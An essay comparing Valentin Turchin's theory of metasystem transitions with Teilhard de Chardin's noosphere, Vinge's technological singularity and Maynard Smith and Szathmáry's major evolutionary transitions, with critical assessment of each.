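# Valentin Turchin's metasystem transitions compared with the major evolutionary transitions, the noosphere and the technological singularity

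## Turchin's theory of metasystem transitions, 1977

Valentin Turchin (1931–2010), a Soviet and later American physicist and computer scientist, held that evolution advances by one kind of step, in which many systems of the same sort come together under a new level of control. He called this step a metasystem transition, and in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) he traced it from the first cells that could move to modern science and industry. He drafted the book in the 1960s, according to *"The Phenomenon of Science", a book on MSTT*, a page from Principia Cybernetica, the project he later helped to found. A Soviet publisher accepted the book but dropped it after his human rights work, including a public defence of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, turned the authorities against him. Columbia University Press published it in English in 1977, the year he emigrated to the United States.

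Three other theories address some of the same questions. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described human thought as a new layer around the Earth, the noosphere, and believed that a final point of convergence, the Omega Point, draws evolution toward itself. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would bring about a technological singularity, beyond which people cannot predict the future. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), traced the growth of complexity to a few changes in how living things store and pass on hereditary information. Of these writers, only Teilhard came before Turchin. Turchin quotes him with approval, and the title of Turchin's book closely resembles that of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*.

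### System, control and metasystem

Turchin took his vocabulary from cybernetics, the study of control in living things and machines. In the book's first chapter, *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, he defines a system as a material object that consists of other objects, its subsystems. He points out that any object fits this definition, so the word has meaning only in the pair "system and subsystem". Cybernetics studies how a change of state in one subsystem affects the states of the others over time. When this organization in time has a purpose, Turchin calls it control.

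The purpose need not belong to a mind. The book's clearest example of control, in *Hierarchical Structures*, is an imaginary sea animal that thrives at 16 °C. One of its nerve cells fires at a rate that depends on the water temperature. Another fires steadily at the rate that matches 16 °C. A third registers the difference between them and makes the animal's shell expand or contract, so that the animal rises into warmer water or sinks into cooler water. The steady rate is the goal, and the animal's movements reduce the gap between that goal and its actual state.

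A metasystem is a system in which one subsystem controls many similar subsystems. Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition*, an entry that Turchin wrote in the 1990s with the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, describes how one arises. Some process makes copies of a system S, perhaps with variations. The copies join into a larger system, S′, which has a mechanism they lacked for controlling how they behave and multiply. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S, and its creation is the metasystem transition.

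Often nobody knows the exact structure of the systems involved, so Turchin also describes the step by what the system does. If A is the activity at the top level of the old system, and A′ is the activity of the new level, then

control of A = A′.

Computing provides an example of metasystem transitions. A mechanical calculator has arithmetic at its top level. John von Neumann's computer design added a second level, a program in memory that determines which arithmetic operation comes next. The programming language Fortran added a third, a translator that produces this program from what the user writes.

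Turchin and Joslyn call the original system S the *scope* of a transition, and the number of systems it joins the *scale*. When an army forms out of conscripts, the scope is the single conscript and the scale is the number of recruits. (In the 1977 book, "scale" means the size of the unit that changes, from a part of the brain up to a whole organism.) The scale can be as small as one, in which case nothing multiplies and a new level of control over a single system is enough. This loosens the original definition, in which multiplication was an essential step, but it suits the computer examples, which didn't involve joining many calculators together.

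In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, Turchin observes that subsystems specialize when they join and lose abilities they needed for independent life, as muscle and nerve cells have done. Principia Cybernetica's *Metasystem Transitions in Biology* later softened this claim, calling such differentiation typical but not necessary.

### The seven stages

Turchin counts seven stages in the history of life. Every stage after the first has a formula of the same shape.

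| Stage | Formula | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical foundations | none | Large molecules that copy themselves |
| 2. Movement | control of position | Organs such as flagella that move the cell |
| 3. Simple reflex, or irritability | control of movement | A direct link from stimulus to response |
| 4. Complex reflex | control of irritability | A network of nerve cells between the two |
| 5. Associating | control of reflexes | Connections that change with experience |
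| 6. Thinking | control of associating | Connections that experience did not supply |
| 7. Culture | control of thinking | Language and shared models of the world |

Turchin based his account of the early steps on how organisms feed. A plant absorbs light through its surface whether or not it moves. A primitive animal absorbs food from the water around it, so even aimless movement helps by bringing it into contact with fresh water. Movement toward food helps more, but it requires sense organs and some link between them and the organs of movement. The hydra, a small relative of the jellyfish, has little more than such links. When pricked with a needle, it squeezes itself into a ball. Turchin (1991) called the simple reflex the stage of the hydra and the complex reflex the stage of the ant, whose behaviour he considered elaborate but complete at birth.

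Associating begins when an animal's own experience can change the connections. If a whistle regularly accompanies a dog's food, the whistle alone will eventually make the dog salivate. But the dog still links only things that occur together in its surroundings.

In the fourth chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin says that thinking starts when a brain can link things that have never occurred together. He gives the example of a dog that a trainer can teach to drag a bench to a fence, climb onto it and jump over. An untrained dog will not work this out, although it knows that the bench can move and will jump over at once if someone places the bench beside the fence. In Turchin's account, the dog cannot picture "bench beside fence" as something to bring about because it lacks imagination, his everyday word for the control of associating.

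Turchin makes the same point more exactly with an example. Suppose an animal knows that from situation A it can get to B, C or D, that from B it can get to E or F, that from D it can get to G, H, I or J, and that from I it can get to B, C or Z. It wants to get from A to Z. No single entry in this table leads from A to Z, so the animal gives up or tries things at random. A human being can work on the table itself, joining its entries in imagination by trial and error before acting, and so finds that A–B–E goes nowhere useful but A–D–I–Z reaches the goal.

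Turchin presents this as a hypothesis, and he concedes that apes have the rudiments of the ability. They stack cubes to reach a lure, and they split a stick that is too thick to fit into a pipe, so the difference between apes and humans looks like one of degree. He places the transition at the moment, which he does not date, when the ability crossed a threshold and began to matter for survival. That is less clear-cut than the formula suggests.

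The last formula, control of thinking, refers above all to language. Turchin gives the example of a scout who watches enemies go in and out of a cave, bending a finger for each one who enters and straightening a finger for each one who leaves. The fingers record a count that the brain alone would soon lose. Language extends the brain outside the body on a larger scale, and all the members of a society can work on this extension together. This is one reason Turchin describes society as a single super-being.

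Joslyn (1986), in a largely admiring review titled *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, doubted that culture belongs at the top of the series. Joslyn argued that a new level of control has to appear after the systems it controls, whereas mind and culture undoubtedly arose together, and other primates may have a rudimentary culture of their own. The objection is hard to answer because Turchin himself describes the highest controlling device at each stage as the most recent one.

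Turchin's seven stages leave out the union of cells into many-celled organisms. He grants that this is a metasystem transition but regards it as purely structural, arguing that it makes no functional difference whether parts of an organism or whole organisms multiply and combine. The seven stages trace the growth of behaviour and, for the most part, of nervous systems. In their later entry, Turchin and Joslyn call the union of cells the classic example of a metasystem transition.

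### Why the search needs a hierarchy

Turchin describes the stages and also tries to show that natural selection had to produce something like them. His main argument relies on counting.

Suppose an animal has *n* receptors, cells that respond to the outside world, and *n* effectors, cells that set off muscles or glands. Each cell is either on or off at any moment, and each receptor is connected to one effector. The effector in each pair either always matches its receptor or always does the opposite, so *n* pairs allow 2^n possible forms of behaviour.

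Now let every effector depend on all the receptors at once. Together the receptors can be in 2^n different states, which Turchin calls situations. A rule for one effector must settle whether it is on or off in each of these situations, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules for it. Each of the *n* effectors can have any of these rules, and the total comes to

(2^(2^n))^n = 2^(n·2^n).

Two receptors and two effectors give four situations, so there are 16 possible rules for each effector and 16 × 16 = 256 forms of behaviour, compared with 4 for the paired arrangement. With three of each, there are 16,777,216 forms, compared with 8. Turchin infers that joining any separate groups of receptors and effectors makes an enormous range of new behaviour possible, and that this is why the evolution of the nervous system has moved steadily toward centralization.

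The same numbers create a difficulty because almost all of the new arrangements are useless or harmful. Turchin estimates that 100 receptors and 100 effectors could be connected by about 10^(10^32) possible nets. Even if every atom in the visible universe checked a billion nets per second, checking a billionth of them would take more than billions of billions of years. Yet higher animals have working nervous systems with millions of receptors.

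His solution is that selection starts with a few elements instead of the whole range at once. Two light-sensitive cells on opposite sides of a body can together be in only four states, which leaves 16 possible rules for a single effector. One of the useful combinations registers the difference in light and lets the animal turn toward or away from the light. Growth and reproduction then copy this combination as a unit. A few such units become the elements of the next round of trial and error, which might yield a cell that responds to the edge of a shadow, and the process repeats at higher levels. Turchin concludes that any complex system that arose by trial and error should be organized hierarchically.

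He had some evidence that real nervous systems look like this. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recorded signals from the frog's optic nerve and found four types of cell in the retina's output layer, which responded to lasting contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and sudden darkening. About a million receptors feed some 500,000 of these output cells, so the retina does much of the sorting before any signal reaches the brain. When experimenters fixed an image so that it moved with a person's eye, the image faded and broke up within seconds. Turchin's explanation is that our remote froglike ancestors needed to detect movement first, and later stages had to build on what was already there, whereas an engineer would have put the detection of still shapes at the bottom of the system and movement higher up.

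The counting argument is sound, but it rules out only a search that goes through complete nets one by one. Natural selection also keeps small improvements, so a net with no levels could get better one connection at a time, however many possible nets there are. Reuse of working units is a good reason to expect hierarchy, perhaps the best one, but the arithmetic does not make hierarchy inevitable. The argument also concerns a different kind of hierarchy from the one in the theory. The frog's retina is a hierarchy of recognition, in which information passes upward and is reduced on the way. A metasystem transition requires a higher level that controls a lower one, and Turchin needs his account of goals, as in the 16-degree animal, to get from recognition to control.

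### Branching growth and the stairway effect

Turchin argues that the rudiments of control must form while the units are still few, because trial and error can handle only a few at a time. Once control exists, more units become useful, and they multiply in great numbers. He calls this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, meaning the level just below the new top. His chief example is the human cerebral cortex. If the cortex stores associations, it should have expanded after the brain began to control associating, and the human cortex is far larger than a horse's or an orangutan's.

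Joslyn complained in his review that Turchin had given little explanation of the law. Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* explained it more fully. A greater variety of units makes improvements in control more useful, and better control in turn makes a further increase in variety more useful. The two processes speed each other up until the system settles at a new equilibrium. The entry also gives an example from chemistry, in which molecules grew to many thousands of nucleotides after the code that specifies proteins by sequences of four nucleotides had appeared.

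The law is one of the more testable parts of the theory, since a case in which units multiplied long before any control over them appeared would count against it. The cortex is a weaker test than it seems, because comparing living species shows that humans have more of it but not whether it grew before or after the new kind of control appeared.

Some transitions make further transitions easy. In *From Step to Step*, Turchin compares this to a small child at the foot of a giant stairway. For years the child cannot climb even the first step, but once it can, it can climb the rest, because the steps are all alike. Tools are the main example. A tool B works on objects of class A, and so stands above them as a controlling part. People then make a tool C to improve tools of class B, and a tool D to improve those of class C. The series has no limit as long as a wider system continues to make the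 steps possible. Turchin calls this wider system an ultrametasystem. Here it is human production, with people as its permanent driving force.

Turchin interprets the later history of technology the same way. Farming brought plants and animals under human control. Metalworking made the material for tools, which people had previously taken as they found it. Engines controlled the moving parts of machines, and automation now controls engines. Turchin calls the metasystem transition "the universal quantum of development", and he assumes that every qualitative change comes from one such transition at some level of a system. This very broad claim depends heavily on what counts as "control".

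### How clear is "control"?

Loren Graham, a historian of science who wrote the foreword to Turchin's book, predicted in 1977 that a central issue for critics would be whether readers could clearly understand "metasystem transition" from Turchin's account.

Some of Turchin's own cases support him. The formula for the second stage is "control of position = movement", yet Turchin says that this movement was at first uncontrolled and unrelated to the state of the environment. A flagellum that beats at random moves a cell without steering it. Elsewhere he describes a transition as the point at which something that outside conditions had fixed becomes variable and open to trial and error. That description fits the flagellum but not the spear with a stone point. He counts the spear as a metasystem transition because its maker has created a system out of two subsystems, although neither the point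 nor the shaft controls the other.

The loosest case is in the entry by Turchin and Joslyn, who write that the control mechanism in the first many-celled organisms amounted to "just holding cells together" and arose through the laws of nature, with no separate part to do the controlling. By that standard, whatever holds a crystal's atoms together would also count as control. Joslyn's 1986 attempt to define the transition mathematically is similarly loose. He represented it as the sorting of at least four subsystems into at least two groups, with fewer groups than subsystems, a definition that would also cover a dozen eggs sorted into two boxes.

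Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist who joined the Principia Cybernetica project in 1990, tried a different foundation. His 1995 paper in Principia Cybernetica's *Special Issue on "The Quantum of Evolution"* defines a system as a constraint on variety, meaning that its parts cannot combine their separate states in every possible way. Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, gives the example of a system with two parts, one with three possible states and the other with two, which makes six combinations. If the system allows only three of these, the other three make up the constraint. In Heylighen's terms, a metasystem constrains how such a constraint can vary. A reflex, for instance, is a constraint because it ties a stimulus to one response out of many. Learning changes that tie within limits, since new ties form only under certain conditions. Control is then a special case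 in which a separate system exerts the constraint.

Heylighen's definition makes it easier to tell constraint from control. Cells that stick together constrain one another, but on a plain reading of the definition nothing controls them. He also treated metasystem transitions as phases of faster change within a continuous growth of variety rather than as clean jumps, which agrees well with the feedback behind branching growth. The drawback is that his definition covers more. His list of the most important transitions has eleven entries, starting with mechanical motion, before there was any life, and it includes sexuality and the differentiation of many-celled organisms, which Turchin's seven stages leave out. Principia Cybernetica acknowledged that Heylighen's definition differed from Turchin's in some respects and that its contributors had reached no consensus on many of the basic questions.

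Joslyn's 1995 paper suggests a stricter test. He argues that control in the standard sense means actively keeping a subsystem in a stable equilibrium while a changing environment disturbs it, through actions appropriate to that end. The 16-degree animal passes easily. Complex reflexes pass when the response depends on a goal as well as the stimulus, as Turchin says it does in the clearest cases, and much learning and planning passes too. Aimless movement fails, and so do cells that merely stick together. Culture is doubtful, because it is hard to name a state of people's thinking that it holds steady. Under this strict definition of control, the theory fits stages four to six, the evolution of the nervous system, fairly well. It covers the first moving cells, the spear and society as a whole only if control is defined so loosely that the definition excludes very little.

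## Forecasts of a next stage by Teilhard, Turchin and Vinge, 1955–1993

Turchin placed culture at the top of his seven stages, but he expected evolution to continue, with people becoming the units of something larger, much as cells had become the units of animals. Teilhard's forecast of a next stage had appeared in 1955, and Vinge's followed in 1993. The three forecasts use similar imagery but disagree considerably about what would cause it.

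### The noosphere and the Omega Point

Geologists describe the Earth as layers: a metallic core, rock, water and air. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess added the biosphere, the layer of living things. Teilhard de Chardin (1955), in *The Phenomenon of Man*, added the noosphere, a "thinking layer" that has spread over the plants and animals since humans became able to reflect on their own thoughts. The biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the English edition, complained mildly that Teilhard had left the word vague, since it could mean either the thinking population or the systems of thought in which people live.

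Teilhard held that consciousness rises with organized complexity, from molecules through cells to animals with brains. He also held that nothing appears in evolution that did not already exist in some obscure form, so he concluded that consciousness had to be present, very faintly, in matter from the start.

To explain why complexity grows, Teilhard divided energy into two components. Tangential energy links a particle with others of the same complexity, and is roughly what physicists measure. Radial energy draws the particle toward greater complexity. A particle with some free tangential energy combines with its neighbours. The combination is more complex, so its radial energy rises, which leads to further combination. Teilhard saw that the total energy of the universe would then keep increasing, which would violate the law of conservation. He answered that a better arrangement may require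 hardly any physical work, and that the increase becomes noticeable only in very complex beings such as humans. This answer is weak, because the law applies to complex beings too.

In the noosphere the process continues with minds instead of molecules. People cannot spread outward forever on a round Earth, so their ideas meet and combine. Teilhard inferred that an evolution that climbs toward consciousness should culminate in a supreme consciousness, the Omega Point. He denied that individuals would dissolve in it. He thought that proper union makes the parts more distinct, and that only love unites people in this way. In his view, Communism and National Socialism had joined people without love, and he compared the result to a crystal rather than the cell he had hoped for.

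The British biologist Peter Medawar called the greater part of *The Phenomenon of Man* nonsense in a 1961 review of the same title in the philosophy journal *Mind*. His main charge was that Teilhard used words such as "energy" and "dimension" as metaphors while still drawing on their scientific meanings. Teilhard calls consciousness a form of energy in one passage, a dimension in another and a sort of particle in a third. Medawar suggested that radial energy might be a confused name for information content, since a fertilized human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. But information content does not measure consciousness. Medawar also objected that Teilhard took the growth of nervous systems as the sign of a direction in evolution, then set plants aside because they have no nervous systems.

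Some defenders replied that Medawar had judged a religious world view as if it were a scientific monograph. This reply concedes a good deal to Medawar, because Teilhard had asked his readers to treat the book only as a scientific treatise. The theologian Charles Raven defended Teilhard in his 1962 book *Teilhard de Chardin Scientist and Seer*. A review of the book reported that Medawar's attack had deeply offended Raven, probably because Medawar refused to take Teilhard's intellectual standing seriously.

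Vidal (2021) offers a more useful defence in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, a commentary on an essay Teilhard published in 1947. Vidal concedes that Teilhard's belief in a built-in trend toward perfection is outdated, but keeps the noosphere as an account of cultural evolution. Genes pass from parents to offspring, but ideas can pass between any people who communicate, so human groups can converge where animal species only branch apart. The Russian scientist Vladimir Vernadsky had already developed a secular version of the idea. In this form the noosphere avoids most of Medawar's criticism, but the Omega Point does not, because the exchange of ideas gives no reason to expect one final centre.

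### Turchin's joined nervous systems

In the fourth chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin credits the word "noosphere" to Teilhard and the French philosopher Édouard Le Roy, and quotes Teilhard's description of man as the "axis and leading shoot of evolution". In the last chapter, Turchin gives the role of leading shoot to science. He argues that scientific models could not exist in any one mind outside culture, and that together they form the growing brain of the super-being that is humanity.

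In Turchin's theory, new levels of control arise by trial and error and can do things that their parts could not, so he did not need radial energy or traces of consciousness in molecules. The trials took place through natural selection until human beings appeared. Now they take place mostly in people's heads, and much faster.

Turchin also rejected the idea that evolution has a final point. He wanted guarantees that no control structure would ever become the highest one permanently, because society would then stop developing. Yet he wrote of a "majestic general plan" of evolution and warned that ethical teachings opposed to it would perish. He called the plan probabilistic, a law that forbids some things without prescribing any. Even so, it plays part of the role that spiritual energy played in Teilhard's account.

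Turchin had no doubt that people's nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, and he thought this might happen fairly soon. The joined network would need a higher system of control, which each person might experience as something alien, outside and above the self. Or the separate minds might merge into a new consciousness, a "single Supreme Soul", that could outlive its members. He found the merger more attractive and more probable, though he gave little reason for thinking it more probable.

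Turchin was less sure that anyone would want it. As knowledge of the brain grew, so would the means of manipulating desire, and people might settle for the stable, contented societies in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley. He also feared that human beings might be unsuitable for it, and that our species could be in a blind alley like ants, whose close societies bring no minds into contact. He advised preserving as many variations as possible, even on a small scale, so that people could return to a path they had abandoned.

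Individual freedom was essential to Turchin's forecast. He believed that the creative acts of individuals drive evolution in the age of reason, and that a totalitarian state that suppresses them destroys the source of its own development. He argued from biology that union and freedom are compatible. Cells in an animal still take in matter and divide, which keeps the animal alive. He wrote that free creation is the corresponding function of a person.

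The comparison with cells also weakens Turchin's argument. Cells in a body divide only within limits that other cells help to set, and a cell that escapes those limits may start a tumour. Turchin himself had observed that units lose abilities when they join. If people joined as cells do, they might keep some of their freedom, but not necessarily the part he valued.

Machines have a smaller role in his forecast. He defined creativity as action that goes beyond an existing system of control, so every creative act is a metasystem transition. Inventing a method for calculating a planet's position is creative, for example, but each later use of the method is repetition that a machine can take over. As scientists formalize more of their language, the boundary between creative and uncreative work moves upward. Turchin expected machines eventually to plan their own experiments, under rules from a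 science of science, but he assumed that people would always work above the boundary. A machine that established new levels of control would count as creative by his definition, but he did not discuss such a machine.

Turchin and Joslyn were bolder in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, written in October 1989 and published in 1990. They foresaw "human super-beings", groups of people who communicate through directly connected nervous systems. They argued that a person is a form of organization with consciousness at the top of its hierarchy of control, and that this organization could survive a change of material. They called this survival cybernetic immortality.

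They gave an evolutionary reason for it. Natural selection tests genes through the bodies they build, so old bodies have to die to make room for new ones. The human brain now produces new ideas itself, so its death serves no purpose. At most, this argument shows that death wastes knowledge and talent, not that evolution will end the waste. Long-lived minds might also obstruct new ideas as well as produce them.

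This was a change from Turchin's view in 1977, when he held that people survive only in what they create and that, like the apes they came from, they "are not worth resurrection". Teilhard had already found survival through our works inadequate. He argued that they pass on a shadow of us, and that each person's own centre of consciousness must survive. The Manifesto comes close to Teilhard's position, with technology in place of the Omega Point.

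Turchin and Joslyn insisted that people must be free to join or refuse, and they expected only a small part of humanity to join. The rest would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the super-beings that would eventually control the universe. Since those who refused would lose all influence, the choice would not be very free. In 1993, Turchin, Joslyn and Heylighen extended the forecast to hybrids of brains and computers in *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, an entry on Principia Cybernetica Web. They left open whether such a being would be an individual or a society.

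### Vinge's singularity

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might achieve it alone. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought building on human beings was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because in humans the hardest problems are already solved. Turchin's joined nervous systems would be one version of this approach.

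In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for a sudden break. If a machine surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, he argued, it could design a better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. That machine could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge added an analogy from evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, while people can test them in their heads thousands of times faster. In Vinge's analogy, a mind that ran such tests far faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Turchin had already described trial and error moving from nature into the human mind, and Vinge extended the idea to whatever came after the human mind.

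Good's conclusion depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. The total time is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years,

and ability grows without limit before the two years are up. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential and there is no such date. If each takes longer than the last, progress slows down. Good's argument does not establish which of these will happen.

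Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and as of late 2026 the later date is still several years away. He also described how the event might fail to happen, with hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and the runaway never starting.

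Computer hardware kept improving well past that date, so the early sign of failure he described did not appear. Faster hardware alone does not show which of the three patterns self-improving machines would follow. Vinge's dates still look better than Good's because only Good's deadline has passed.

Vinge was more pessimistic than Turchin about human choice. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban would only let someone else make the advance first. He thought human extinction was possible. Even in the best future, he saw a problem with immortality. A mind that never grew would end up repeating itself like a loop of tape, while one that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves would have no fixed self. Vinge expected the boundaries between persons to dissolve,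 unlike Teilhard, who had expected union to make each person more distinct.

### Hyperbolic growth and the global brain

Turchin knew that the growth of his own time could not extend far into the past. At about two per cent a year, he calculated, there would have been just two people on Earth a thousand years ago. The rate of growth must itself have risen. Heylighen makes this the starting point of Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity*, where he compares Vinge's forecast with hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but a hyperbola does so at a definite date. One that roughly matches the growth of world population up to the middle of the twentieth century is

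N = 215,000 / (2027 − t),

where N is the population in millions and t is the year. For 1950 it gives 215,000 / 77, or about 2.8 billion, close to the true figure of 2.5 billion. For 2020 it gives 215,000 / 7, or about 31 billion, when the real population was near 8 billion. The formula implies a yearly growth rate of 1 / (2027 − t), which is 1.3 per cent in 1950 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell as people had fewer children. The curve described the past fairly well and still gave no warning of this, because it contains nothing about why people have children.

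Heylighen's own extrapolation reached infinity around 2035. He noted that population growth was already slowing, and he warned against taking such dates literally. But he thought knowledge and intelligence might escape the limits on material things. That is too hopeful, since research needs people, computers and energy, all of which are finite.

Heylighen and Joslyn tried to connect Vinge's idea to Turchin's theory in *The Future of Humanity*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web. By the law of branching growth, units multiply rapidly while a new level of control forms above them. Thinking is now expanding rapidly, so they concluded that a new level is probably forming above it. However, rapid growth can have other causes, and in Principia Cybernetica's own account of the law, the growth ends in a new equilibrium. The law would therefore predict a steep rise that levels off, and doesn't support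 a rise without limit.

They called the new level the "global brain". Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2012) describes it as the network formed by people, computers, stores of knowledge and the links between them, which no individual, organization or machine controls. This is close to Vinge's second route, in which a network becomes superhumanly intelligent, and very different from Good's single machine.

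Heylighen gave a reason for preferring the network in another 2012 work, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*. He argued that intelligence has to be embodied because it depends on rich and constant interaction with the world through senses and action, and that a program improving itself inside a closed box therefore could not become superhuman. This is a fair objection to an isolated machine, but it is weaker against AI systems that learn from human records, use tools and work alongside researchers.

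Heylighen criticized writers who expected a global brain to emerge simply because people communicated more. In his view, they had ignored the threat to such a network's cohesion from free riders, who enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Some of these writers had pointed out that the world would soon have ten billion people, which they believed was also the number of neurons in a brain, although the usual estimate by then was nearer a hundred billion.

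Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that pressure to conform restrains free riders, and that groups with more cooperative rules outcompete the rest. Heylighen added that projects such as Wikipedia give people little reason to free-ride, since sharing knowledge does not use it up. The role given to conformity fits badly with Turchin's forecast, which relied on individuals who were free to oppose their whole society. And if nothing controls the network, it is hard to see how it counts as a metasystem in Turchin's original sense.

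| | Teilhard de Chardin | Turchin | Vinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New unit | All human minds, united in the noosphere | People with directly connected nervous systems | A superhuman computer, network or enhanced human |
| Driving force | Radial energy and love | Trial and error, now through human creativity | Competition and self-improving intelligence |
| End point | The Omega Point | None; further transitions must stay possible | None; the singularity limits prediction, not progress |
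| Individuals | Become more distinct as they unite | Probably merge (1977); become immortal and stay creative (1989) | May merge, outgrow their old selves or die out |

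## The major transitions in evolution, from 1995 to 2026

Turchin expected people to join into a larger being much as cells once had, but he said little about why cells stay joined. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry made this a central problem of *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They identified eight transitions:

1. Molecules that copied themselves came together inside compartments, the forerunners of cells.
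2. Separate genes joined to form chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over the work of RNA, which had both stored information and driven chemical reactions.
4. Simple cells such as bacteria gave rise to eukaryotic cells, the larger cells with a nucleus that make up animals and plants.
5. Sexual populations developed from asexual ones.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
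7. Solitary animals formed colonies in which some members do not breed.
8. Primate societies became human societies with language.

*Early evolution without a tree of life* points out that half of these steps happened early in the history of life. Much of the theory therefore has to rely on models and on comparisons between living species.

In most of the eight transitions, units that once reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. A liver cell, for instance, cannot leave the body to found a new animal. The parts also divide the labour. RNA, for example, had to be both easy to copy and good at driving reactions. Once DNA stored the genetic information, proteins could take on a much wider range of forms, because nothing had to copy them directly.

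Many transitions also bring a new way of passing on information. Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) stressed this feature for the whole series in *The major evolutionary transitions*. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, adds that a new system of inheritance usually starts with a few alternatives and only later allows a practically unlimited number. For example, a stretch of DNA 100 units long, with four possible units at each position, has 4^100 (about 10^60) possible sequences, far more than the number of organisms that have ever lived.

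### Why the parts do not wreck the whole

Free riders can exploit any group whose members cooperate. A cell that takes its share of food and spends all of it on its own reproduction will leave more descendants within the group than a cell that works for the others. The danger is greatest early in a transition, when the members can still reproduce alone.

Selection between groups can oppose this. Szathmáry and a colleague showed how in 1987 with a model known as the stochastic corrector. Suppose a primitive cell needs two genes, A and B, and grows fastest with equal numbers of each, but A copies itself faster than B. The cell starts with two copies of each gene and has five of A and three of B by the time it divides. Chance then deals four copies to each daughter. There are 70 ways to choose the first daughter's four. In 30 of them she gets two of each gene. In another 30 she gets three of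 A and one of B, which leaves two of each for her sister. The chance that a division produces a balanced daughter is therefore

(30 + 30) / 70 = 6/7.

A becomes more common inside the dividing cell, but balanced cells keep arising by chance, and these outgrow the others. Szathmáry explains that selection between groups is strong here because each group is small, has only one parent and receives no migrants.

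*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with a similar result. Rainey's colleagues mixed red and green strains of a bacterium in 60 small wells, where an equal mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, both strains persisted. Because the experimenters did the selecting, the result shows that selection on groups can overcome selection on cells, but not how often the right conditions occur in nature.

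Relatedness is a simpler safeguard. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping can spread when

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For cells that descend from one fertilized egg r is 1, apart from new mutations, and any benefit greater than the cost is enough.

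The biologist David Queller called unions of relatives fraternal transitions and unions of different species egalitarian ones. Relatedness cannot protect an egalitarian union, so the partners need some other guarantee that neither will reproduce in ways that harm the other. Mitochondria, which supply most of a eukaryotic cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. If two strains of them competed inside a cell, the one that copied itself faster might win even if the other served the cell better. Animals usually inherit mitochondria only from the mother, and the fertilized egg destroys the few that arrive with the sperm. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry interpreted this as a way to prevent such competition.

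Once the parts depend on each other, a transition is hard to undo. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this contingent irreversibility. It explains why a union lasts but not why it began, since the first partners could still have separated. Parts do escape in rare cases. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers that spread from one dog or Tasmanian devil to another and evolve as lineages of their own, although they still need other bodies to live in.

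### Many-celled animals in the two accounts

In Turchin's scheme, a cell divides many times, its copies stay together, and a new level of control makes them do different things. This explains what the cells gain by staying together, because a coordinated body can behave in ways that no single cell can, but not why a cell would remain under control when it could reproduce faster by escaping it.

Some multicellular organisms form when separate cells gather into a group, as slime moulds do. In animals, the daughters of one cell stay together, so the cells are almost genetically identical. Szathmáry thinks the first advantage of forming a group was probably size, which helped with feeding or dispersal. Groups later evolved controls on cell division and a way for cells to pass on their specialization, so that a liver cell produces more liver cells even though it has the same DNA as a nerve cell.

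Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm. A mutant liver cell can still multiply and form a tumour, but its descendants normally die with the animal. Cancer shows that selection among cells continues, though the body usually keeps it in check.

Selection between groups also requires groups that reproduce, but reproduction is itself a complex ability that has to evolve. Rainey suggests that the surroundings can supply it at first. He imagines bacteria that form mats around separate reeds in a pond. When a mat collapses, cells from another mat colonize the empty reed, so one mat has in effect produced another. Mats whose cells make this more likely will spread, and later they may evolve a life cycle that no longer needs the reeds. Laboratory populations have evolved such cycles. Rainey also argues that cells that initially cheat and leave the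 group can become its means of reproduction, in which case policing every cheat would have prevented the transition.

The biologists say much less about how a body coordinates its actions, which is the subject of most of Turchin's stages. Szathmáry lists the nervous system and the adaptive immune system among the unsolved problems of his theory. He calls both systems filial transitions, meaning new systems of variation and selection that arise inside an organism. The 2023 paper *Transitions in cognitive evolution* extends the theory's approach to cognition and comes closer to Turchin's subject.

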